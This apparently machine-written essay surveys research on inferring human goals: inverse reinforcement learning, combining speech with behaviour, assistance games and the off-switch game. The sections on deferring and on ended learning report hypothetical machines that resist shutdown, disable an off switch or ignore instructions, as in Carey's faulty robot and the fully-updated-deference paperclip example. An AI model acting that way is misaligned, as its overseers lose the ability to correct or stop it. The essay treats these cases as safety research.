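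These principles rule out the reading that Ana hates coffee and reliably fails to avoid it. They are less helpful in explaining why she makes tea when she is tired. If she wants tea on those mornings, all her actions are reasonable. If she always wants coffee, her tastes are steadier but her actions are less reliable. An interpreter could defend either reading as charitable.

Armstrong called preferences an interpretation, suggesting that goals are only a convenient way of describing people. Lewis disagreed. He thought the principles of interpretation define what it is to believe or want something, so if one interpretation fits a person best, it is a fact that the person wants what it ascribes to them. He also believed that if two very different interpretations ever satisfied every principle perfectly, this would show that philosophers had not yet found all the principles.

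Davidson accepted that several readings could be equally good, but thought this harmless. He compared them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. The comparison works when the readings differ only in how they describe a person, but it fails for tired Ana. The hotter of two days is hotter on both scales, whereas the two readings of Ana differ on which drink she prefers. On Lewis's view, then, it can be a fact that Ana wants coffee when she is rested, even if, without some further principle to settle it, there is no fact about what she wants when she is tired.

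### Values as structured or changing

Other critics accept that people have values but doubt that a reward function is the right way to represent them. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she does not want flu. A program that sees her visit the clinic may wrongly infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, and fail to infer that she wants to avoid flu.

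De Font-Reaulx proposes computing the value of an outcome as its intrinsic value plus the value of the difference it makes to the chances of other things the person cares about. Suppose that having flu is worth −10 to Miriam and avoiding it is worth 0. She puts her risk of flu at 10% without the vaccine and 2% with it, and a sore arm makes the vaccination itself worth −0.3. Vaccination raises the expected value from −1 to −0.2, a gain of 0.8, so its total value to her is 0.5. If she learned that this year's vaccine did not work, the gain would disappear and she would not get vaccinated. A machine with an accurate model of why she valued the vaccine could predict this, and could also predict what she would think of a new treatment that nobody had yet offered her.

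This is a good reason to represent the connections between values, but not a decisive objection to reward functions. Ana disliked the walk to the shop, but it was worth taking because it led to coffee. IRL can treat vaccination the same way if its states include having flu and its model includes how vaccination affects the risk. The mistake about Miriam comes from leaving flu out of the model. De Font-Reaulx acknowledges that reinforcement learning with a model of the world already has the basic tools. De Font-Reaulx also regards values as psychological facts, so the argument is about how to represent them, not whether they exist.

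A reward function puts everything on one scale, but in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that some human values may have no common measure. They add that preferences leave out much of what people mean by words like "kind" or "fair". Thoma's flat-hunter illustrates the first point. If she has no rate of exchange between space and commuting time, scoring each flat with a single number misdescribes her, however carefully a program chooses the numbers. Bernheim and Rangel's partial ranking would describe her better, but a machine using it would need another way to choose between unranked flats.

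Values also change, sometimes because of the machine that is trying to learn them. Suppose a robot serves Ana only tea for a month and she comes to prefer it. The month was a failure by her original preferences but a success by her new ones. A robot that aimed to satisfy her later preferences would have the motive that Armstrong and Mindermann warned about, to make her easy to please. But a robot that always deferred to her original preferences might prevent changes she would welcome, such as learning to enjoy exercise. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues compared eight possible definitions of what a machine should aim for in such cases. Each either led to undesirable influence or made the machine too averse to risk.

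A commenter on *Future directions for ambitious value learning* asked whether a machine could understand that the values it was learning were "interim", because people were still working out what they really wanted. Another commenter compared values to laws, which people revise when their picture of the world changes, and suggested studying these revisions before writing a utility function. Under both suggestions, the machine would have to learn how people's values change instead of learning a fixed ranking. It would then need to know which ways of changing someone's mind are legitimate, and people disagree about that.

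### Clear cases and vague ones

One response is that people's main goals are clear even if the details are vague. The anchoring experiments provide some support for this. After 90 students had priced the scream, Ariely and colleagues asked them to rank it among ten other annoyances, including missing a bus and having a blood test. The students' social security numbers had made a large difference to their prices ($5.76 on average for students with high numbers, $3.55 for the rest) but had no detectable effect on the ranking. The students seem to have had a fairly stable idea of how unpleasant the sound was and a much less stable idea of how much money that was worth.

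Some preferences are clear enough for a robot to rely on, such as Ana's preference for coffee over dishwater. But important decisions often depend on how much of one thing a person would give up for another, and the experiments found the most arbitrariness in these trade-offs. When people chose between noise and vinegar, one earlier question doubled the amount of noise they would tolerate. Someone planning a city constantly has to trade housing against parks and quiet against convenience. For ambitious value learning, many of the decisions that matter most might therefore depend on vague preferences.

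### What people would endorse on reflection

Another response is to aim for what people would want after thinking carefully, even if they do not want it yet. The statistician Leonard Savage described his own experience of this in 1954, and Infante and colleagues use it to show where the idea is weak. Savage considered two choices between gambles:

- $500,000 for certain, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
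- An 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000.

Like many people, Savage preferred the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500,000 in the second, which violated his own theory of rational choice. To see why, he imagined a lottery with a hundred tickets. In each choice, 89 tickets pay the same whichever gamble he takes, so only the other eleven can matter. For those eleven, both choices are between $500,000 for certain and a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. Savage decided he preferred the certain $500,000, changed his answer to the second choice, and felt that he had corrected an error.

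Infante and colleagues do not object to Savage changing his mind, but they see no reason to think he had found the only correct answer. He used a third preference, about the eleven tickets, to settle the conflict between the other two. Another person could give more weight to their feeling about the second choice and give up the certain $500,000 in the first. Thoma thinks there is often no psychological fact about which answer better reflects a person's attitude to risk. In such cases, reflection would create the preference instead of uncovering it.

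A machine could treat a conclusion as more reliable if the person would reach it through many different ways of reflecting. This would work for mistakes like misreading an energy tariff, which almost any careful review would expose. But where different ways of reflecting led to different conclusions, whoever chose between them would also be choosing the goal. If the machine guided the reflection, it could lead the person to an answer that suited the machine and then truthfully report that they endorsed it.

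### Building a utility function

A machine could instead construct part of the answer openly, as Armstrong proposes in his 2019 research agenda on synthesising a human's preferences into a utility function. He starts with partial preferences, which are the comparisons people make when they imagine two situations and judge one better. The machine would combine these into one utility function. Where they conflicted, it would rely as far as possible on the person's own views about which preferences should count for more, and otherwise on default rules. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* describes a related framework of Armstrong's as aiming for an adequate utility function instead of a perfect one.

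Infante and colleagues would have less reason to object to this, because they accept tidying up a person's preferences to fit a model, as long as nobody describes the changes as corrections of the person's errors. They compare it to assigning home addresses in a model of unemployment. The model may require every job seeker to have one address, although some people have two and others have none. Economists assign one somewhat arbitrarily and do not claim to have discovered where the person really lives.

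The weakness of Armstrong's approach is that the same partial preferences can produce different utility functions, depending on how the machine weighs them and which defaults it uses. If there is no true function to compare them with, we need another standard for judging which are adequate. It is easy to reject a function that nearly everyone would find horrifying, but much harder to choose between two that seem reasonable and recommend different cities. In those cases the designers' defaults would determine the recommendation, even if the machine presented it as what the person wanted.

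Charlie Steiner, who also works on value learning without a ground truth, suggests that a machine should interpret people as they would want to be interpreted. This would give people more control over the defaults, but the machine would first have to interpret what they said about interpretation. Its designers would still have to choose a starting point, though they could try several to see how much the results depended on the choice.

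## The view that behaviour must be combined with other evidence

A machine that asks people how to interpret them already uses more evidence than their choices. Many researchers would also have machines learn from stated wishes, comparisons of outcomes, approval, corrections and written principles, as well as from behaviour. Developers already train AI models on some of these. Current methods include rankings of a model's answers and trial-and-error learning from human or AI feedback, according to a research brief by IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich.

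Christiano's table already includes everything a person would say, so in one sense what people say is not new evidence. The proposal is to interpret speech and other actions with different behaviour models. Ana may reach for the wrong tin at six in the morning because she is half asleep, and she may misdescribe her tastes at noon because she wants to sound sophisticated. A machine with an accurate model of how each kind of action goes wrong can use one to check the other.

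### Why different errors help

Suppose Ana's choices and her statements each point to the drink she really prefers 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Both are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both are wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. When they agree, they are therefore right 0.64 / 0.68 = 94% of the time. When they disagree, the machine can't determine which is right, but it can detect the error and ask her.

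Combining choices with statements does not help if their errors always occur together. The two would then never disagree, and their agreement would be right only 80% of the time. Bob, the smoker in Steinhardt and Evans's example, may be in denial about what cigarettes do to him. If so, he will smoke and say that he is happy smoking, so his statements cannot correct what a machine infers from his behaviour. His sister may know better. Armstrong's *Humans interpreting humans* proposes the normative assumption that one person's model of another's preferences and rationality is evidence about both, which would let a machine use her opinion.

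Extra sources can help even when nobody makes mistakes, because each may leave something different undetermined. On mornings when the jar is full, Ana's choices show that she prefers coffee to tea, but not whether she minds walking. Asking her to compare a morning walk with a morning at home would show how she feels about walking, but not which drink she prefers. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved more generally, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, that if each of two sources can distinguish some reward functions that the other cannot, the two together leave fewer possibilities than either does alone.

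It is less clear how much combining evidence helps in practice. Skalse and colleagues found that most of the data sources they studied leave much the same things undetermined when all the data comes from one environment, so watching Ana in several environments might help more than adding another kind of feedback in her kitchen. They also assume in their theorem that the program's model of how people produce each kind of data is exactly right, though they think this is unlikely.

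### One formula for many kinds of feedback

To combine a cup of coffee, a spoken request and a shove on a robot's arm, a program has to express all three as evidence about the same reward function. Jeon, Milli and Dragan give a recipe for this in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, which the person makes approximately in line with the reward function. The program needs to know what the options were and what each would mean for the robot's behaviour. A *grounding function*, written ψ, supplies the meaning by turning an option c into something the robot does. The probability that the person chooses c is then

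P(c | r) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

where r is the reward for what the robot does and the sum runs over all the options c′. If an option could lead to several behaviours, the program uses their average reward. This is the Boltzmann formula again, but the options no longer have to be actions in the task itself.

Suppose that a robot is vacuuming at six in the morning and Ana switches it off. Pressing the button stops the robot for the rest of the morning, and doing nothing lets it carry on. Let β = 2. If Ana values a clean floor 1 unit more than quiet, she presses the button with probability 1 / (1 + exp(2)), or 12%. If she values quiet 1 unit more, the probability is 88%. An observer who began by thinking the two equally likely would be 88% sure after one press that she prefers quiet, and the robot could apply this on other mornings instead of only stopping on this one.

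The table shows how the recipe applies to other kinds of feedback.

| What the person does | What they could have done instead | What their choice means for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates a task | Done it in any other way | Do what the person did |
| Picks one of two behaviours | Picked the other | Do what the person picked |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Pushed it differently | Follow the planned path, bent smoothly through the new point |
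| Gives an instruction | Given a different instruction | Do any of the things that fit the instruction |
| Praises the robot | Scolded it | Do what it just did, not what the person had expected |
| Writes a reward function | Written a different one | Behave as that function makes it behave in the situations the designer tested |

A program can avoid taking feedback too literally by considering what other feedback the person could have given. A robot could obey "Do not go into the water" by never moving. But someone who wanted the robot to stay still would probably have said so, and a program that considers the other available instructions can work this out. Written principles are not in the table, but a program could similarly treat them as a choice among the principles that someone might have written.

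Even the state of a room can be evidence of what people want. If the shoes by the front door are in a neat row, someone must have arranged them that way, so a robot should probably not kick them aside. When people can give several kinds of feedback, which kind they choose is also evidence. Someone who switches a robot off when she could have nudged its arm has probably seen a problem that a nudge would not fix.

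The program combines several pieces of feedback by multiplying their probabilities. Each piece has its own options, its own grounding function and its own β, so the program can treat a considered comparison as more reliable than a shove. Multiplying is valid only if the pieces are independent once the reward function is known, meaning that an error in one does not make an error in another more likely.

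Every entry in the table is also an assumption that may be false. Ana may have left the vacuum cleaner running because she couldn't find the button, so switching it off wasn't an option for her. People's comparisons of a system's behaviour, which reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses for training, can also be wrong. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) considers people whose answers depend on what they believe the system can do. Someone may prefer a short route to a longer one because they expect the robot to follow it accurately. If the trained robot would stray from the short route, they should have picked the longer one. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person might infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

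### A smoker who says she wants to quit

Carla smokes but says she wants to quit. One hypothesis, H1, is that she values smoking. Another, H2, is that she values quitting and smokes because of cravings. Suppose the probability that she smokes on a given day is 0.9 under H1 and 0.8 under H2, and the probability that she says she wants to quit is 0.2 under H1 and 0.9 under H2.

An observer who starts out undecided and sees her smoke for one day gives H2 a probability of 0.8 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 0.47. Seeing her smoke barely changes the observer's view, because both hypotheses predict it. Adding the statement multiplies the figure for H1 by 0.2 and the figure for H2 by 0.9, which gives 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for H1 and 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 for H2. The probability of H2 therefore rises from 0.47 to 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80.

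The result depends on the 0.2, the probability that someone who values smoking would still say she wants to quit. Suppose Carla is talking to her doctor, and nearly everyone tells a doctor this. If the probability under H1 is also 0.9, the statement favours neither hypothesis, and the probability of H2 returns to 0.47.

The observer can also go wrong by counting the same evidence many times. Suppose Carla smokes on 20 days and makes her statement once, and the statement is again informative. If the program treats the days as independent, it multiplies the odds of H2 by 0.8 / 0.9 for each day, or by about 0.095 in total. The statement multiplies the odds by 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. The resulting odds are 0.43 to 1, a probability of 0.30, so the program infers that Carla probably values smoking.

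But a craving that makes her smoke on Monday will still be there on Tuesday. Suppose that under H2 there is a 0.8 chance that her craving is strong enough to make her smoke every day, and that otherwise she has already stopped, while under H1 there is a 0.9 chance that she smokes every day. Then 20 days of smoking provide no more evidence than one day, and the probability of H2 stays at 0.80. Counting repeated statements separately would also exaggerate the evidence. If Carla said on 20 days that she wanted to quit, and the program counted each time separately, the statements alone would multiply the odds of H2 by more than ten trillion.

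Each source therefore needs its own behaviour model, covering when people are sincere, what influences them and which of their errors have a common cause. Combining sources still requires a normative assumption, but a different one. An observer who sees only Carla's smoking has to decide directly whether it is a mistake, while an observer who also has her statement has to decide when to trust what she says about her own life. The second assumption is easier to defend, partly because researchers could test some of it. They could check whether people say the same thing in an anonymous survey as they do to a doctor, and whether they pay for help with quitting when nobody is watching.

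The rest is still a normative choice, like choosing between Ana's wishes at six and her wishes at noon. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to speech, because a planner can include a habit of saying the opposite of what the person wants.

### Rules for when speech and action conflict

In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah suggested assuming that inferences from speech and action should mostly agree, and adding rules for when they do not. He was optimistic about this approach, but in 2018 he knew of no work that tried to resolve such conflicts. He later took up the problem in *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021), which starts with the example of a woman who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may mention toast only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but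 give in to temptation.

They argue that multiplying probabilities can fail badly here, because at least one of the behaviour models assigns a high probability to a wrong answer. Suppose a program calculates from what she says that there is a 99% chance she wants toast, a 1% chance she wants pasta and a one-in-a-million chance she wants cake. From her past meals, it calculates 99% for cake, 1% for pasta and one in a million for toast. If the program started with equal probabilities for all three, multiplying these figures and rescaling them gives a 98% chance that she wants pasta, even though each source gave pasta only 1%.

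Another common rule is to add the two reward functions. In an example from the same paper, an assistant has to book one of four flights. Its owner says she wants the shortest, but she has usually taken cheap ones.

| Flight | Penalty, going by what she says | Penalty, going by past bookings | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | 82 | 18 | 100 |
| $2, 5 hours | 47 | 23 | 70 |
| $6, 2 hours | 24 | 56 | 80 |
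| $9, 1 hour | 18 | 82 | 100 |

Her statement implies that an hour is nine times as bad as a dollar, but her bookings imply that a dollar is nine times as bad as an hour. If the assistant added the two reward functions, an hour and a dollar would count as equally bad, and it would book the five-hour flight. It would also have no reason to check with her, because the sum is a single reward function that doesn't represent any uncertainty about what she wants. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think the assistant should instead consider trade-offs that would favour each of the four flights, and ask her before booking.

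Until it gets an answer, a machine should avoid steps it can't undo. In their kitchen example, a robot can turn flour into dough for cake or toast, or use the flour directly for pasta. If the robot is sure that either her words or her meals are right about everything, it should make the dough, then stop and ask whether she wants cake or toast. But if each source could be wrong about a different food, she might want neither, so the robot should leave the flour alone in case she wants pasta. A robot that allows for more ways of being wrong can do less useful work before asking.

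Their own method simulates a robot that follows one reward function on some runs and the other on the rest. It then uses IRL to find a single reward function that would explain the mixture, and repeats this with different proportions of the two. They proved that a robot acting on any of the resulting functions earns at least as much true reward as it would by acting on the worse of the two original ones. This protects the owner from a strange compromise like the pasta, but not from a mistake that both sources share.

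People could also say which source they want the machine to rely on. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), Shah suggested that IRL might help to infer *meta-preferences*, such as how a person would want an algorithm to infer their preferences. Armstrong's research agenda gives such preferences priority. According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, the machine sorts a person's partial preferences by level and combines them from the top down, updating its procedure after each level. If Carla says, "When my cravings and my plans conflict, go by my plans", the machine would settle that preference before considering the cigarettes.

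This rule respects a person's own view of their mistakes, which is a good reason to prefer it to a formula that a programmer chose. But people can be wrong or insincere about their mistakes, and also when they judge whether a statement is honest. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong considers training a machine on a database of statements that people have labelled as lies or half-truths. The labels are also human statements, so the machine would still be relying on what people say. Someone who falsely says "I am not racist" may also say that they were telling the truth. If other people do the labelling, the machine relies on their biases instead. The Stanford course text *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* treats deciding when to override stated preferences as a choice about which preferences to respect, not merely a technical choice.

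### Armstrong's optimistic and pessimistic scenarios

The number of such assumptions a machine would need depends on how cleanly preferences, beliefs and biases separate. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes two possibilities. In the optimistic one, people label a few examples, such as "the anchoring effect is a bias" and "people often fail to think of options they have never seen", and the machine generalises from these to rough categories of preference, belief and bias. It can then use the categories to interpret psychology papers, novels and encyclopaedias, which contain far more information than the labels do. The machine could recognise a sentence as a sincere report, a joke or a lie and learn from it accordingly, whereas without the categories it could only predict that someone would write it.

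In the pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. The machine's concept of a preference is a mixture of all three, and each correction fixes the error only near the new example. Armstrong illustrates the difficulty with a remark attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. To interpret it, a reader would need to ask whether Herodotus really said this, what he had lived through and how far he was exaggerating. Answering those questions requires already knowing how people's preferences, beliefs and biases usually work. A machine without that knowledge could read every book in the world and still not know what to take literally. Greater intelligence would not help, just as it would not help a machine learn to recognise images from wrongly labelled photographs.

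Armstrong takes this scenario seriously mainly because some biases closely resemble preferences. In *Anchoring vs Taste*, a person will pay more for chocolate if it contains nuts, and also if they have just seen a film in which someone pays £100 for chocolate rather than one in which someone pays a penny. Armstrong counts the nuts as a matter of taste and the film as a bias because they affect the person's judgement through different mental processes. He describes an imaginary agent that behaves identically but has the two processes swapped, so that the film reveals a preference and the nuts a bias. Other biases take different forms. *What are biases, anyway?* points out that limited thinking changes how someone predicts consequences, while weakness of will changes how much weight they give their goals. A machine that has learned to recognise one kind of bias may therefore fail to recognise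 another.

People manage to interpret each other despite this. Armstrong accepts that a machine could learn to do the same if it can isolate the part of the brain that interprets other people, and then use it. But that part may be entangled with everything else, and the machine would need some understanding of how people interpret each other to find it. Steven Byrnes asked in the comments whether even a perfect model of the brain would help without a function that picked out the preferences. Armstrong replied only that he was about to publish a post on that question. He is more hopeful in *Figuring out what Alice wants*, where he calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because a machine could copy the assumptions that people share about each other without anyone deriving them from first principles.

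Another commenter, Sammy Martin, proposed comparing what people do with what they approve of. He argued that preferences should affect both, whereas many biases affect one more than the other. For example, people discount the future more steeply in their choices than in their stated preferences. A machine with data on both could treat what they have in common as a sign of preference and what differs as a sign of bias. Martin expected that the machine would still need some labelled examples, but perhaps far fewer, and he thought the method would help even in the pessimistic scenario.

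Martin's proposal suits Carla, whose cravings affect what she smokes more than what she says. It also suits someone who sincerely approves of treating everyone equally but favours their own group when hiring. It would help less with the anchoring effect, since a person who has just seen the expensive film might both pay too much and approve of the price. It would mislead where approval is less honest than behaviour, as when someone praises opera but happily watches football every evening. Martin acknowledged that the method fails if preferences change more than biases do between acting and approving. He left it to experiments to determine how much a machine could learn from such differences.

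## The view that a machine can help without knowing a person's full goals

Some researchers think that engineers can build very helpful machines without first solving the whole goal inference problem, because many useful kinds of help don't require knowing a person's full goals. A robot can bring Ana her coffee without knowing how she would weigh her health against her career, and if it is unsure whether she wants milk, it can ask.

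### Ambitious and narrow value learning

In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on the website Arbital, Christiano described two versions of learning what someone wants. A machine that had learned a person's values in the ambitious sense could go on pursuing them after the person died. It might also spend years on projects the person would never have chosen, because it had worked out that they served the person's real goals better. *Narrow value learning* means learning the smaller goals a person is pursuing at the time, such as arranging a meeting for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a software bug without creating new ones. The machine may correct what the person would recognise as errors, but it doesn't replace their plans with very different ones.

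Unlike a scheduling assistant, the ambitious version needs answers to questions on which people contradict themselves, such as how to balance their own welfare against that of others. It also has to cover situations that nobody has faced, including the effects of technologies that do not exist yet.

In *What is narrow value learning?*, Shah defines narrow value learning as any method that produces the behaviour people want in a limited domain, without expecting it to work in unfamiliar situations. This includes even imitation, and nearly all existing work on IRL. A narrow learner can still outperform its supervisor, who may recognise a good result that she could not have produced herself. Shah also treats narrowness as a matter of degree. A program that learns which food someone likes is much narrower than one that helps with their long-term goals.

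Christiano himself raised the worry that a clever enough machine will be able to make far better long-term plans than people can, and that people will eventually want to use those plans. He replied that some narrow goals are useful for almost anything, such as keeping people in control of their machines, gaining resources and understanding the world better. A machine could use its full ability to pursue these goals and leave people to decide how to use the resources. It could also help them think more carefully about what they value.

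This reply depends on the machine having the right idea of control. If a machine picks which facts its owner sees before she decides, it is unclear whether she is really in control. Christiano accepted that machines would need a robust concept of control, but thought they could keep asking their users as circumstances changed.

### Assistance games

In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) set out this approach. As in Russell's proposal, the machine starts out uncertain about the reward and keeps learning as it acts. Both receive more reward when the machine understands the person better, so the machine has a reason to ask questions and the person has a reason to teach.

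In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ, a number between 0 and 1 that only the person knows, and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so staples are worth slightly more. If the person ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that she preferred staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead made one of each, her own items would be worth only 1, but the robot would make 50 of each, worth 50. She would give up 0.02 to gain 4.1. Her best strategy is to make one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

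A standard IRL program assumes that people do whatever is best for them at the time, so it would misinterpret this lesson and infer from one of each that θ was exactly 0.5. The machine therefore needs a behaviour model that includes teaching and matches how the person really teaches.

### When it pays to defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same approach to examine when a robot would let a person overrule it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person permit or veto it.

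Suppose a robot is deciding whether to tidy Ana's desk. It estimates a 0.6 probability that tidying is worth +1 to her and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −1. Tidying without asking has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot asks and Ana never errs, she permits the tidying when it is good and vetoes it when it is bad. Asking then has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so the robot should ask.

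Now suppose that Ana gives the wrong answer with probability e. She permits a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so asking is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.6 − e

This is more than 0.2 only if e is below 0.4. If the robot were 95% sure that Ana wanted a tidy desk, acting at once would be worth 0.9 and asking would be worth 0.95 − e, so it should ask only if e were below 0.05. In both cases, the robot should ask if Ana is less likely than the robot to be wrong. Higher stakes make asking more attractive. If the robot is 95% sure but a mistake would be worth −10 instead of −1, it should ask if e is below about 0.34.

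The robot's decision to defer therefore also depends on its model of human error. If it sets Ana's error rate e at 0.1 when she is half asleep and answering at random, it will ask her when it would do better to act. If it sets e too high, it will ignore a veto it should have obeyed.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot in this game never does worse by asking a perfectly rational person. They also gave an example where deferring would be a bad idea: a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. Designers could make a robot defer more by making it less sure of everything, but in the team's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Excessive doubt did more damage when the robot had more actions to choose from.

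### What happens when the machine stops learning

Uncertainty makes a machine cautious only while it expects to learn more, as *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* points out. Shah made the related objection in *Future directions for ambitious value learning* that once a machine has used all the evidence it can get, it will maximise the average of the remaining reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. That average is itself a single reward function, so all the difficulties of finding the right one return.

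Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a version of this for a robot that has finished learning and acts alone. For example, if the robot has narrowed θ to between 0 and 1/3, with every value equally likely, it behaves exactly as if it were certain that θ was 1/6.

The average can also depend on the arbitrary scale of each reward function. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that Ana prefers coffee by 1 and that she prefers tea by 1. On average, the two drinks are equally good. If a programmer doubles all the numbers in the second reward function, it still describes a person who prefers tea, but the average now favours tea. With only one reward function, doubling every reward would not change the robot's choice. Another Arbital essay notes that when a machine acts on a range of possible goals, it is tricky to decide how to aggregate them.

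Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, calls the resulting obstacle to human control the problem of *fully updated deference*. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates it with a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The colour is the only part of human values it has understood. When people try to switch it off, they can point out that they know their favourite colour and it does not. But by its own standards, the machine does better to resist, find out that the colour is red, and make red paperclips. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged a similar gap in their model, in which the robot could learn only from the person's use of the off switch. With other sources of information, a robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide.

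Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error could make a robot ignore a person's instructions. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the person knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. A working robot treats the person's instructions as evidence about θ. But there is a 10% chance that the robot's reward function has a plus sign where the minus should be. A robot with this fault calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it takes the risk whatever the person says.

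In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50. Across all games, this loss averages 2.5 per game, which is more than the person can gain in even the best game. An off switch doesn't help if the robot can ignore it, because the faulty robot values switching off at 0 and the risky action at 2 or more. If the programmers instead force the robot to obey the switch, the person can ask for the safe action and switch off any robot that starts to do something else, which gives an average result of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can avoid the switch, the losses return. Carey concluded that shutdown should depend on one small piece of code that engineers can check, rather than on the whole reward function being right.

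One reply is that the machine's starting assumptions cause the problem, not its uncertainty. If the true reward function is among its hypotheses and its model of human behaviour is right, it will become confident of the right goal. People could not switch it off, but they would have little reason to. A commenter on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* described such a system as "aligned but not corrigible" (not open to correction). This describes the ideal case fairly, but it assumes a solution to the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann showed observation alone cannot solve.

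In reply to the blog post, Russell argued that learning human values is much easier than writing them down. He compared it to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where a program that calculates the root is real progress over guessing it. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning values would be simpler than a full description of them, but objected that a machine with the wrong rule will still not let anyone switch it off. According to Astral Codex Ten, Russell disagreed and thought the machine would let people switch it off, for the reasons given in the original work.

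Yudkowsky's objection holds for a machine that has finished learning and is wrong about what the person wants. It is weaker for a household robot whose owner keeps changing her mind and meeting new situations, since her vetoes could give the robot new information for years. But Carey's faulty robot ignores the person from the first move, so continued learning protects people only from errors that the machine's hypotheses allow for.

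### A test in Minecraft

Early assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. In a version of the building game Minecraft, a person constructs a house from a blueprint that the assistant cannot see. Both gain a point for each correct change to a block and lose one for each wrong change. The assistant's neural network predicts which block the person wants in each position and what the person will do next. The assistant learns to choose its actions by searching ahead with these predictions.

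Laidlaw and colleagues needed simulated people to train the assistant, and they compared eight models of human behaviour. Two of these, including one that approximated Boltzmann rationality, assumed that people pursue the reward almost as well as possible. Working alone, these two completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%. A model that combined planning with imitation of five real players completed 26%. Assistants trained with the two reward-maximising models did worst when paired with the full range of simulated people. The assistant's performance therefore depended on its model of how people behave, even in a game with a precise goal.

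With the combined model, a simulated person working alone needed 245 building actions per house on average. The assistant reduced this to 179 and built about a quarter of the house itself. A rival assistant, trained to imitate an expert human helper, reduced it only to 241. Sixteen real people built a house alone, with each assistant, and with an expert human helper. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and the human expert's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. If a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, the new assistant could infer the mistake and remove others.

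This is good evidence that a machine can work with a very large range of possible goals. It is weaker evidence about the disagreements over human values, because every participant had a blueprint, so none of them had to decide what they wanted and nobody had to judge whether a participant's wish was a mistake.

### Helping without inferring rewards

A machine might also help people without inferring their goals, by giving them more control over what happens. Myers and colleagues (2024) trained assistants to do this in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. The paper calls this control *empowerment* and measures it by the mutual information between a person's current action and the future, which is how much the action reveals about what happens later.

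Suppose Ana is equally likely to reach for coffee or tea. If the coffee jar is full, her choice determines what she drinks, and the mutual information between her choice and her drink is 1 bit. If the jar is empty, she ends up with tea either way, and the mutual information is 0 bits. A robot that maximises her empowerment will therefore refill the jar without knowing which drink she prefers. But if Ana always reached for coffee, the mutual information would be 0 bits even with a full jar, and the robot would get no reward for refilling it.

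Myers and colleagues proved that greater empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the person's average reward if the machine looks far enough ahead, every state is reachable, and the person follows the Boltzmann formula. The method itself makes no assumption about how people choose, but the proof that it helps them depends on that formula. The average is over a wide range of possible goals, all equally likely, so the guarantee does not cover any particular person.

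They tested the method in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, with a simulated human player. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

| Kitchen | New empowerment method | Reward inference | Earlier empowerment method | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

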